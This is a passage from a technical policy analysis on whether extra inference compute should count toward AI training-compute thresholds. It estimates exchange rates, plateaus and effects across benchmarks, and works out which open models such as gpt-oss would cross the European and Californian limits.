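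Each slope is calculated from only two points, which can't show whether a curve bends, and one unlucky run would change the slope. The ratio of two such slopes is even less reliable, because it becomes huge when the smaller model's gain is close to zero.

The larger model tended to have the advantage on benchmarks that Epoch AI rates as harder, though the two rankings don't match exactly. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference replaces training most effectively on harder, longer tasks, because larger models gain more per token on them. This seems backwards, because inference can only replace training if the smaller model catches up by running for longer, and on hard tasks it gains little from doing so.

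Suppose the larger model leads by 8 points at low effort. If the smaller model gains 8 points per OOM of tokens, it needs 1 OOM to match the larger model's low-effort score, and k is 0.95. If it gains only 2 points per OOM, it needs 4 OOM, and k is 0.24. The smaller model's low gain on SciCode therefore suggests weaker substitution on hard tasks, which agrees with Snell and colleagues. The larger model's steep slope still matters because it means that large models can become considerably more capable with extra inference.

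### Where scores stop rising

The best recent evidence on plateaus comes from a UK AI Security Institute paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The study tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, letting them use far more tokens than usual and submit as many as 999 answers to each problem. On five of the benchmarks, it compared the results with those at the usual budget. The last column of the table divides each gain by the increase in tokens, measured in orders of magnitude.

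| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
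| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The total gain on TerminalBench looks small only because the usual budget was already near the maximum. For each tenfold increase in budget, its scores rose almost as fast as those on FrontierMath, where the average covers only twelve problems and varied widely between models. The large gains on FrontierMath also suggest that Snell and colleagues' pessimism about hard questions does not always hold. Difficulty depends on the model, and newer models can make progress on problems far harder than those in school competitions.

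The other two benchmarks test cyberattacks. In the first, models had to find hidden strings by breaking into computer systems, and all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The second simulates a 32-step attack on a network, and three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The researchers told the models when they had succeeded, which is realistic because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked.

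Feedback can greatly increase the gain from repeated submissions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they weren't. Even the lower figure is generous, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct, whereas in real use somebody would have to pick the right one.

The plateau also depends on how a user divides the tokens. On HealthBench, longer runs hardly helped, but when the researchers split the same number of tokens among ten attempts and counted the best one, the success rate rose from 50 to 78 percent. On FrontierMath, the same change raised it only from 62.5 to 65.3 percent. A regulator who tested only long runs would conclude that extra inference is almost useless for medical questions, but this would be wrong if users could recognise a good answer among several attempts.

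These results measure the gain from inference but not from training, so they don't give a value for k. But k must be about zero where extra inference adds nothing and extra training still helps.

### Agents that run for a long time

An agent can use its earlier work to improve its next attempt, so it might do better than independent sampling would. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four agents on fourteen open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster, where a computer can score every attempt. The agents could use up to 100 million tokens per session.

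The yardstick is independent sampling. If one system takes n independent attempts at a task and an identical system takes m, each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the first system wins with probability n / (n + m). With ten times as many attempts, it wins 10 times out of 11, a gain of 400 Elo points. Independent sampling therefore always gains 400 points for each tenfold increase in attempts, whatever the task.

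Several agents at first improved faster than fresh starts would have. With the tasks pooled, all four were improving more slowly than fresh starts by the largest budgets, though they still found better solutions. The turning point varied between tasks and agents. On one packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions gave a rating 264 points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones.

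Other tests had mixed results. In *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up the software that runs AI models, one long run beat several short ones in nine of twelve comparisons with equal computing time. Short runs were competitive when the agent had to improve a single small operation, but did worse every time on whole systems. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents trained other models. Extra tokens helped when the goal was school-level arithmetic, though about 90 percent of the improvement came in the first half of the budget. On harder goals, progress stopped when the task needed a strategy that the agent hadn't started with.

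Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, found the least benefit from extra inference compute. They tested ten agents on searching, coding, reasoning and using tools. To study longer runs, they made agents keep working until a set budget ran out. Scores typically rose a little and then levelled off or fell, and some fell from the start. The agents often lost correct answers they had found earlier. Making several attempts raised the chance that at least one was right, but the agents were poor at telling which.

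These results may differ because the agents' work was checked differently. Liu and colleagues kept an agent's best-scoring attempt, so its score could never fall, whereas Li and colleagues' agents had to judge their own work.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, deliberately built tasks on which longer reasoning would reduce accuracy. In one, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, then some irrelevant mathematics, and has to say how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 percent of the time with long reasoning. With five distractions in the question, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent on its shortest answers to 30 percent on its longest.

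Longer reasoning may not have caused the errors in the second result. Gema and colleagues let the model choose how long to reason and then ranked its answers by length, so confusion may have caused both the long answers and the mistakes. R1's accuracy did not fall in this way when they set the reasoning budget themselves. They also found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, so the effect seems limited to particular kinds of question.

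On such tasks, k is negative if we apply the definition literally. A regulator should not give a model credit for this, because a user can always choose a shorter reasoning setting. The sensible measure is the best score at any amount of inference up to the limit, which can't fall as the limit rises.

### One rate, several rates or the highest

Using one average k for everything would be a problem if k differs between tasks. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP runs at 1,000 times its baseline inference and hasn't reached a plateau, and that k is 0.3 for advice that depends on specialist knowledge and 1 for hacking. These values are invented, but the evidence on checking makes it plausible that k is higher for hacking.

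| Rate | Training-equivalent compute (FLOP) | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge, 0.3 | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Average, 0.65 | 8.9 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Hacking, 1 | 10^27 | Yes | Yes |

Under the average exchange rate, the model is above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP but below the Californian threshold of 10^26 FLOP, even though it can hack as well as a model trained with ten times the Californian limit.

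A separate rate for each area of risk would fit the evidence better. Each area would also need its own plateau, which can matter more than k. A k of 1 with a plateau at 10 times the baseline multiplies training compute by 10, while a k of 0.5 with a plateau at 10,000 times the baseline multiplies it by 100. The duties would have to differ by area too. If crossing the threshold in any one area triggered every duty, the highest rate alone would decide the outcome. A law could instead require only security tests for a model that crosses only the hacking threshold.

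Using the highest rate everywhere is simpler and safer, but it covers many more models. With a k of 1 and a plateau at 1,000 times the baseline, every model trained with more than 10^22 FLOP could cross the European threshold. The highest rate should at least come from dangerous tasks, since how well search works in board games is no reason to regulate a chatbot. If the threshold is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, a false alarm may lead to little more than an extra evaluation, which is an argument for setting the rate high.

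Separate rates seem the best of the three, but regulators don't yet have the data to set them. McFadyen and colleagues measured how hacking improves with inference compute. To calculate k from those results, someone would have to run the same tests on models that differ mainly in training compute, and then do the same for other dangerous tasks. Biology will be harder to test than hacking, because checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

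## Is the exchange rate the same for different model families, and does it last?

Two models of the same size can gain very different amounts from longer reasoning. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared the shorter and longer answers of eight open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right 45 percent of the time in its longer answers and 22 percent in its shorter ones. QwQ-32B, a model of the same size from the same developer, was right 58 percent of the time at either length. DeepSeek's R1 did worse with longer reasoning, falling from 61 percent to 48.

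Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to each model's reinforcement learning after pre-training. Their grouping is loose, because they count one model as better on hard problems when it reasons for longer, based on a difference of one percentage point. The models also set their own reasoning length, so length may not have caused the errors. Even so, a regulator who measured k on Qwen3-32B would have little reason to apply it to R1.

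### Small models trained on more data

Developers can spend the same training compute on a large model or on a small one that sees more data. In April 2026, Roberts and colleagues published a formula that covers this choice and repeated attempts together:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / n^γ

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and n the number of attempts at each question. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to test results, including E, the error that would remain with unlimited training and attempts. Error is based on the probability that at least one attempt is right. The formula adds the term for attempts to a standard scaling law for training.

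Roberts and colleagues don't calculate an exchange rate, but their formula implies one. For compute-optimal models, the terms for parameters and data shrink together as a power of training compute, C_tr^(−a). Along an equal-performance curve, the gain from extra attempts has to cancel the loss from less training, which gives:

k = (γ × attempts term) / (a × training terms)

The attempts term is G / n^γ and the training terms are A / N^α + B / D^β, so k falls as a user adds attempts and rises as a developer adds training. If γ were 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts would halve k. The multiplicative rule assumes that k is constant, so it can match this formula only over a short range.

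Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained at 12 levels of compute from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP. Other researchers had already trained 85 of them. Roberts and colleagues overtrained the other 21, meaning they used far more data than the compute-optimal rule of about 20 tokens per parameter recommends.

At the highest level of training compute, a 37-million-parameter model could make 27 attempts for every two by a 455-million-parameter model with the same inference budget. The smaller model had trained on roughly 3,100 tokens per parameter. The table shows the share of questions that the best model of each kind solved in at least one attempt, with its parameter count in brackets.

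| Task | Overtrained | Compute-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, predicting a missing word | 49.9% (37M) | 27.3% (455M) |
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 57.9% (37M) | 18.4% (901M) |
| Simple knowledge recall | 14.6% (84M) | 5.8% (901M) |
| SciQ, science questions | 1.2% (37M) | 0.22% (611M) |
| SciQ, after fine-tuning on the answers | 66.8% (84M) | 57.6% (347M) |

The overtrained models performed best on all eight tasks. They also performed best after fine-tuning on each of the three tasks with suitable training data, although the best ratio of data to parameters moved partway back toward the usual rule. Roberts and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

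These models are tiny, and the largest training run used about 400,000 times less compute than the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Roberts and colleagues nevertheless extrapolate their recommendation up to that threshold. When they fitted the formula to the 85 existing models and used it to predict the overtrained ones, its average error was only 2.8 percent, but that was a much shorter extrapolation. They also didn't test long reasoning or reinforcement learning.

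Counting a question as solved if any attempt is right also favours small models, because they get the most attempts. In *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, Emadi (2026) warns against using such scores to choose between systems, since a user receives only one answer.

### What this means for the baseline

Pistillo and Villalobos would count only inference compute above the level of a compute-optimal model. But the ratio that defines such a model, 20 training tokens per parameter, is optimal only if the developer ignores the compute used and the performance gained by running the model many times. For a developer who plans to draw many samples, the best model for the same training budget is smaller and uses less inference compute per token.

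For a training budget of 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP, the usual rule gives 462 million parameters, about 12 times as many as the small model in the table. Even if a regulator corrected the units and compared whole requests, the small model could write 12 times the ordinary number of tokens before the regulator counted any excess. The regulator would therefore be most lenient toward the models best suited to heavy sampling. With k at 0.7, it would underestimate the small model's training-equivalent compute by a factor of nearly 6.

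This error is probably growing. Ruiloba Portilla found that the ratio of models' actual sizes to the compute-optimal sizes for their training budgets falls by about 42% a year. A compute-optimal baseline would therefore give the typical new model a free allowance that grows 1.7-fold a year. A baseline set at each model's own ordinary request avoids this problem because the model's size cancels out.

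### Sparse models

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its subnetworks, called experts, for each token. A developer can add experts while keeping the number used per token the same. By the usual estimates, this changes neither the training compute nor the inference compute per token.

Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model can change its abilities. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, kept rising. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first but could then fall, even though the models kept getting better at predicting their training text.

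When Nakamura and colleagues used extra inference to take a majority vote over 128 answers, scores went up, but the models with too many experts still did worse. Reinforcement learning did not close the gap either. A combined formula would give all these models the same training-equivalent compute, although some are clearly better at reasoning than others.

Nakamura and colleagues argue that reasoning needs enough training data for each parameter, including those that are idle for a given token, and that 125 billion tokens gave the experts in the largest models too little. They accept that more data could move the best design back toward sparser models. The result is therefore a reason to measure k within one model family at a time rather than to write a fixed correction into law.

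### Counting memory traffic

A FLOP count also leaves out the work of moving data between a chip's memory and its processors, which can take longer than the arithmetic. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) explains that for a mixture-of-experts model, this work depends on how many requests the chip handles together. If a model has 128 experts in a layer and uses 8 for each token, the chip loads 8 experts to process a single token. For a batch of 32 tokens, it loads about 112 on average, by the paper's formula, because different tokens need different experts. The arithmetic per token is the same in both cases.

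Long reasoning creates a bigger memory problem because, for each new token, the chip has to reread stored results for all earlier tokens. The total memory traffic therefore grows with the square of the answer's length. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds this traffic to the FLOP count, converting it to FLOP using the ratio of a chip's arithmetic speed to its memory speed. By this measure, the paper estimates that for answers longer than about 4,000 tokens, relating tokens to one another takes 10 to 1,000 times as much compute as the arithmetic that the simple formula counts.

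Including memory reduces the token counts of small models most, because the results they store for each token are large compared with the models themselves. Qwen3-0.6B takes up 1.2 gigabytes but needs another 3.5 to store results for 32,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B has over 50 times as many parameters but needs only 8 gigabytes for the same text. Counting only FLOP, Sadhukhan and colleagues equate 8,000 tokens from a model with 14 billion parameters to 24,000 from one with 4 billion. When they include memory, the equivalent for the smaller model falls to about 9,000.

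One paper concludes that someone with a fixed inference budget should first move to a larger model, up to about 14 billion parameters in the Qwen3 family, and only then use more compute for longer reasoning or more attempts. In a family distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the turning point was 7 billion parameters.

Memory also changes k if we measure inference by hardware time. Where the squared term dominates, reasoning ten times longer takes a hundred times as much hardware time, so a k of 0.7 in tokens becomes 0.35 in hardware time. Repeated attempts of a fixed length avoid this, since ten attempts take at most ten times as long as one. When Sadhukhan and colleagues changed the software so that models reread only the most relevant earlier tokens, the hardware time for long answers grew much more slowly and the smallest models became competitive again.

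Memory traffic doesn't change what a model can do with a given number of tokens, so there is no good reason to include it in a formula meant to track capability. But it does affect who can afford the extra inference, and it makes a small model with a huge reasoning budget more expensive to run than FLOP counts suggest.

### What reasoning training is worth

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measures the value of reasoning training in ordinary training compute. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of one company's models to their training compute. They used the curve to find the training compute that corresponds to a reasoning model's score, then divided that by the compute used for the model's non-reasoning counterpart.

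For o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, the estimate was about 9. Across three mathematics and science tests and several pairs of models, estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Ord's proposal to set a threshold 100 times lower for reasoning models therefore matches the top of this range, while the central estimate would support a threshold 10 times lower.

The tenfold figure includes the effects of both reasoning training and longer thinking. To separate the two, Epoch AI used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking, and assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added. The training and the extended thinking contributed about equally. With extended thinking, the model wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

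These numbers give a rough value for k. If the total gain is tenfold and thinking accounts for half of it on a logarithmic scale, then using 10 to 20 times more tokens has the same effect as 3.2 times more training compute. That puts k between 0.38 and 0.5, lower than most of the earlier estimates. If the total gain is 100-fold, k is twice as high, so the data hardly narrow the range.

The gains were also uneven. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the multiplier was four times as large on a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier as on GPQA Diamond. On about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, reasoning models did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts. Most of the other benchmarks have easily checked answers, and reasoning training works best on such tasks, so the average gain on everyday tasks could be lower.

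A model trained with less compute can be more capable than one trained with more. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many tasks, including coding. A training compute threshold set between the two would have caught only GPT-4.5, the older and generally weaker model on such tasks. Epoch AI did not expect this to last, because companies were increasing reasoning training so fast that it would soon take up much of the training budget.

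### Ord and Epoch AI on reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about what happens as reasoning training grows. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns compared with inference. He starts with two charts that OpenAI published with o1. They show that using 100 times more inference compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics contest, from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, the model would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference.

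Later models fit the pattern. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other tests, though Ord only infers that OpenAI had again increased reinforcement learning tenfold.

On Ord's figures, the exchange rate k is about 2 for compute used in reinforcement learning. For pre-training, Ord uses older estimates from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson, which put k at about 0.67. One exchange rate can't be right for both, but a legal formula normally starts from a single training compute total that combines them.

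Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and raises reinforcement learning from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP. Total training compute rises by 9 percent, but by Ord's rates the model improves as much as if pre-training had doubled. Raising reinforcement learning from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP gives the same improvement, but the total rises 5.5-fold. The total therefore understates the gain when reinforcement learning is small and overstates it when reinforcement learning is large. Epoch AI can find that reasoning training yields large gains for the compute used, even though Ord calls its scaling inefficient, because a tenfold increase takes little compute when the starting amount is tiny.

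Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin, because it rests on a few points from OpenAI charts that give no absolute amounts of compute. Better methods can also make performance rise faster as reinforcement learning compute increases. In one experiment at much smaller scale, the slope was more than twice as steep with an improved method as with a standard one. If OpenAI achieved the same improvement, k for reinforcement learning would fall from 2 to 1.

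The reply accepts Ord's other main claim, that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer reasoning useful. Ord and Epoch AI differ over how much of the early gain came from length. Using Epoch AI's data on Claude, Ord attributes most of the gain to length, whereas Epoch AI attributes half. They seem to differ because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, and Epoch AI's method credits the benefit of those tokens to training. Ord compares the models at the same number of tokens, which is the better method for estimating k.

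### Trends by release date

Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 analysis also examines how inference scaling has changed over time. It plots score against tokens, with a separate curve for the models released in each half-year, on four tests of mathematics, science, expert knowledge and reasoning over long documents.

Newer models score higher with the same number of tokens, but the curves still flatten in every period. Gains per tenfold increase in tokens fell consistently on AIME and fluctuated on the other tests. The fall on AIME may partly be due to the test itself, because a model that already gets nearly everything right has little room to improve.

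The number of tokens at which scores peak has generally grown, with the long-document test as the main exception, so a plateau measured on an old model may be too low for a new one. But this measure is fragile because it counts the tokens used by only the best run in each period, and one model that uses unusually many tokens could shift it.

These trends don't show whether k has changed. k also depends on the training slope, so it can fall if extra training becomes more valuable, even while the inference slope stays level. To track k over time, Ruiloba Portilla would have needed enough runs in each band of training compute, at each number of tokens, in each half-year. The public data are too sparse for that, and the estimate from GPQA Diamond is a snapshot.

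The upward movement of the curves may matter more to a threshold than any drift in k. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about 60-fold a year, or 1.76 OOM. At a k of 0.7, a year of this progress is equivalent to multiplying inference compute by about 330. The 60-fold estimate depends on subjective weights for different levels of capability. It also compares scores with training compute alone, so some of the apparent progress may come from newer models that reason for longer. A regulator who lowered the threshold to reflect this progress and then adjusted for extra inference would count part of the same gain twice.

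Tokens have become more productive. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score that December. A baseline of 1,000 tokens therefore represents more work in a new model than in an old one.

The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance is falling too, though estimates of the rate differ widely. Epoch AI, in its reply to Ord, estimates that it falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. Ruiloba Portilla gets a median factor of 73 for one index of benchmarks, and 27 with a different averaging method that excludes an outlier. Even at a factor of 10 a year, a result that costs 10,000 times the ordinary amount today would cost the ordinary amount in four years. Most of the fall comes from new models and better hardware, so it doesn't mean an old model's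 exchange rate has improved.

### Gains from outside the model

A model can become more capable after release if somebody finds a better way to run it. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers with others from GovAI, calls improvements that don't depend on a better base model "non-model gains". It defines inference gain as the improvement in capability from using more compute when a model runs. Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, elaborate prompts or teams of agents. Asset gain comes from resources that the developer and testers don't have, such as classified data.

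One example is recursive self-aggregation, a method with which Qwen3-4B, a model of 4 billion parameters, performed about as well as o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. The method was new, so a plateau test on Qwen3-4B before the model's release could have missed this, because it would have measured performance only with the best method known at the time.

Tools are harder still to fit into a combined formula. Epoch AI notes that tools raise o3's scores a lot without any more training. A model that writes a short program to do a calculation, instead of reasoning through it, may even use fewer tokens, in which case its score goes up while its training-equivalent compute goes down. A researcher who measures k with tools for one model and without them for another will confuse the effect of the tools with that of inference.

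Goemans and colleagues conclude that rules tied to a model and its pre-release tests will become less effective as such gains grow, because a developer can't predict everything that others will do with the model. They would keep these rules and add others for companies that build powerful systems on top of models, for AI agents and for cloud providers. But they doubt that cloud providers could spot misuse from heavy inference alone, since legitimate customers may use just as much.

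The paper also considers the objection that the base model still limits what extra inference or tools can achieve. Most of the impressive demonstrations so far have used models at or near the frontier, which supports this objection. The paper replies that even if the best systems still need the best models, more people will be able to reach dangerous capabilities with weaker ones. It is a policy argument and doesn't measure the size of the gains, so it can't show how fast this is happening.

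Their most useful suggestion for a combined formula is that developers test what somebody with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for the model's absolute limit. Testers could then fix the budget and tools for a plateau test in advance, and repeat the test on the same model when better methods appear.

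## Which models would a combined formula catch?

To see which models a combined formula would catch, we can work out how much inference each one needs to reach a threshold T. Setting C_tr × (I / I0)^k equal to T gives:

I / I0 = (T / C_tr)^(1/k)

A model trained with a tenth of the threshold compute reaches the threshold at 10 times the baseline inference if k is 1, 27 times if k is 0.7, and 100 times if k is 0.5. Most measured values of k lie in this range. Unless otherwise noted, the calculations below use the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, with inference measured in tokens per task and an ordinary request to the same model as the baseline.

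### The two gpt-oss models

Anyone can download gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and run them for as long as they like, so they are a good first test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and the smaller one a little over a tenth as many. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second. If the chips averaged 33 percent of that speed, training gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that gpt-oss-20b used one-ninth as much compute, or about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

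The larger model would reach 10^25 FLOP at 2.0 times its baseline if k is 1, 2.8 times if k is 0.7 and 4.2 times if k is 0.5. For the same values of k, the smaller model would need 18, 63 and 331 times its baseline.

Both training figures are estimates. If the chips ran at 20 to 60 percent of peak speed, the usual range, gpt-oss-120b used between 3.0 and 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. With k at 0.7, it would cross the threshold at 5.6 times the baseline on the low estimate and 1.2 times on the high one. The true training figure could be even lower, because 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP implies about 160 trillion training tokens for a model with 5.1 billion active parameters, which is a lot. OpenAI says only that there were "trillions".

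### Six more models

Most of the other training figures come from the usual estimate based on active parameters and training tokens. DeepSeek's (2026) report on the V4 models gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro, and 13 billion and 32 trillion for V4-Flash. DeepSeek (2026) gives 16 billion and 45 trillion for the later V4.1-Flash. *ÜberWeb* (2026) uses the same method for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The figure for Qwen2.5-72B comes from Epoch AI's database, and *EngGPT2* (2026) calculates its own model's total from chip-hours.

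| Model | Training compute (FLOP, estimated) | Crosses at, k = 1 | k = 0.7 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 | 5.7 × 10^22 | 175 | 1,600 | 31,000 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 × 10^23 | 18 | 63 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.6 × 10^23 | 12 | 33 | 135 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
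| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.06 |

The last three columns show multiples of the baseline and ignore any plateau.

The formula hardly matters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because its estimated pre-training compute is already just under the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Another 3 × 10^23 FLOP of later training would take it over without counting any inference. EngGPT2, by contrast, would need at least 175 times its usual inference to reach the threshold, and probably far more.

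The formula also affects models near California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so with k at 0.7 it would cross the threshold at 1.9 times its baseline inference compute. GPT-5, which Epoch AI believes used less training compute, would need a larger multiple, although it is better at many tasks.

### Sensitivity to k and to the training estimate

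At 1,000 times the baseline, gpt-oss-20b counts as 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP if k is 0.5, 6.9 × 10^25 if k is 0.7, and 5.5 × 10^26 if k is 1. It exceeds the European threshold in all three cases, but exceeds the Californian one only when k is 1. The highest figure is 1.5 OOM above the lowest, while the two thresholds are only 1 OOM apart.

In general:

spread in OOM = (highest k − lowest k) × log(I / I0)

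Varying k between 0.5 and 1 changes the formula's result by one order of magnitude (OOM) when inference compute is 100 times the baseline, and by half an OOM or less when it is below about 10 times. A regulator could therefore use a rough estimate of k for models like gpt-oss-120b, which cross the threshold early whatever the value of k. For small models with huge inference budgets, the choice of k can determine whether they cross it at all.

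Errors in the training figure also grow, because if C_tr is wrong by some factor, the crossing point is wrong by that factor raised to the power 1/k. Epoch AI considers its "confident" estimates accurate to within a factor of 3 and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. With k at 0.7, these errors could shift the crossing point by factors of up to 4.8 and about 130, respectively.

When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of 2.2-fold. In a check against known figures, the estimate for Qwen2.5-72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is under it. Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models such as o1, because their extra inference changes the relationship between training compute and scores. Outsiders therefore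 know least about the training compute of the models that a combined formula is meant for.

### Low or high effort as the baseline

The gpt-oss models have low, medium and high reasoning settings. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, gives medium as the default. A request at any of the three settings could reasonably count as ordinary.

Whether gpt-oss-120b is regulated can depend on which effort level is the baseline. In *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of biased answers, the model averaged 24 reasoning tokens at low effort and 86 at medium. If low effort is the baseline, medium effort is 3.6 times as much inference, and with k at 0.7 the model counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. It counts as only 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the threshold, if medium effort is the baseline.

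Even this result depends on the value of k and on which tokens we count. With k at 0.5, the model stays under the threshold with either baseline. The figures of 24 and 86 include only reasoning tokens. If each answer added 50 tokens, the ratio would fall from 3.6 to 1.8, and the model would count as 7.5 × 10^24, still under the threshold, even with the low baseline and a k of 0.7.

The ratio between low and high effort also varies by task. The table gives three examples from *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning; *Mine Odyssey* (2026), which tests agents on spatial tasks; and *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026). The multiplier in the last column uses k = 0.7.

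| Task | Model | Tokens at low effort | Tokens at top effort tested | Ratio | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical reasoning | GPT-6.1 Sol | 520 | 3,330 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Spatial tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 73,200 | 249,900 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Office work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 539 | 938 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

A model with as much training compute as gpt-oss-120b needs a multiplier of about 2.0 to reach the European threshold. If its token use rose in the same way and low effort were the baseline, it would cross the threshold on the first two tasks but not on office work. With the extra tokens, Claude Opus 5's success rate rose from 35.0 to 50.6 percent, while the office agents made the same decisions at both effort levels. A multiplier of 1.5 for office work would therefore raise a model's combined total even though the extra tokens didn't change the agents' decisions.

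Using the same baseline number of tokens for every model would avoid arguments about effort settings, but it would treat models that generate more tokens as more capable. On one language task, the average number of reasoning tokens at each model's highest-usage setting ranged from 1,076 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7,611 for GPT-5.2, according to *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026). With a baseline of 1,000 tokens and k at 0.7, their multipliers would be 1.05 and 4.1. If each model's average at that setting were its baseline, both multipliers would be 1, and GPT-5.2 could generate about seven times as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.6 before its multiplier rose above 1.

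### A cap at the plateau

Under a cap, a model that plateaus at P times its baseline can count as at most C_tr × P^k, so no amount of inference will take it over the threshold unless:

C_tr ≥ T / P^k

For gpt-oss-20b, the point where improvement levels off matters at least as much as k. If the model levels off at 10 times its baseline, it never reaches 10^25 FLOP, even with a k of 1. If it levels off at 100 times, it can cross that threshold with a k of 0.7 or 1 but not 0.5. If it keeps improving to 1,000 times, it can cross with any of the three k values. EngGPT2 crosses only if it keeps improving to 1,000 times and k is 1.

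OpenAI's results suggest that the effort level at which gpt-oss-20b's scores plateau depends on the task. On AIME 2025, a mathematics test, the model scored 37.1, 72.1 and 91.7 percent at low, medium and high effort without tools. On a test of airline customer service, it scored 32.0, 42.6 and 38.0 percent. The cap would therefore be at medium effort for customer service and at high effort or beyond for mathematics.

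A provider's top setting can also be past the point where more compute improves results. On *CaveBench*, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got 21.5 percent of its final answers fully right at medium effort and 8.0 percent at high effort, where it used about 10 percent more tokens. A rule based on the top setting would assign the model more training-equivalent compute even though it performed worse at that setting.

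### How many models would come into scope

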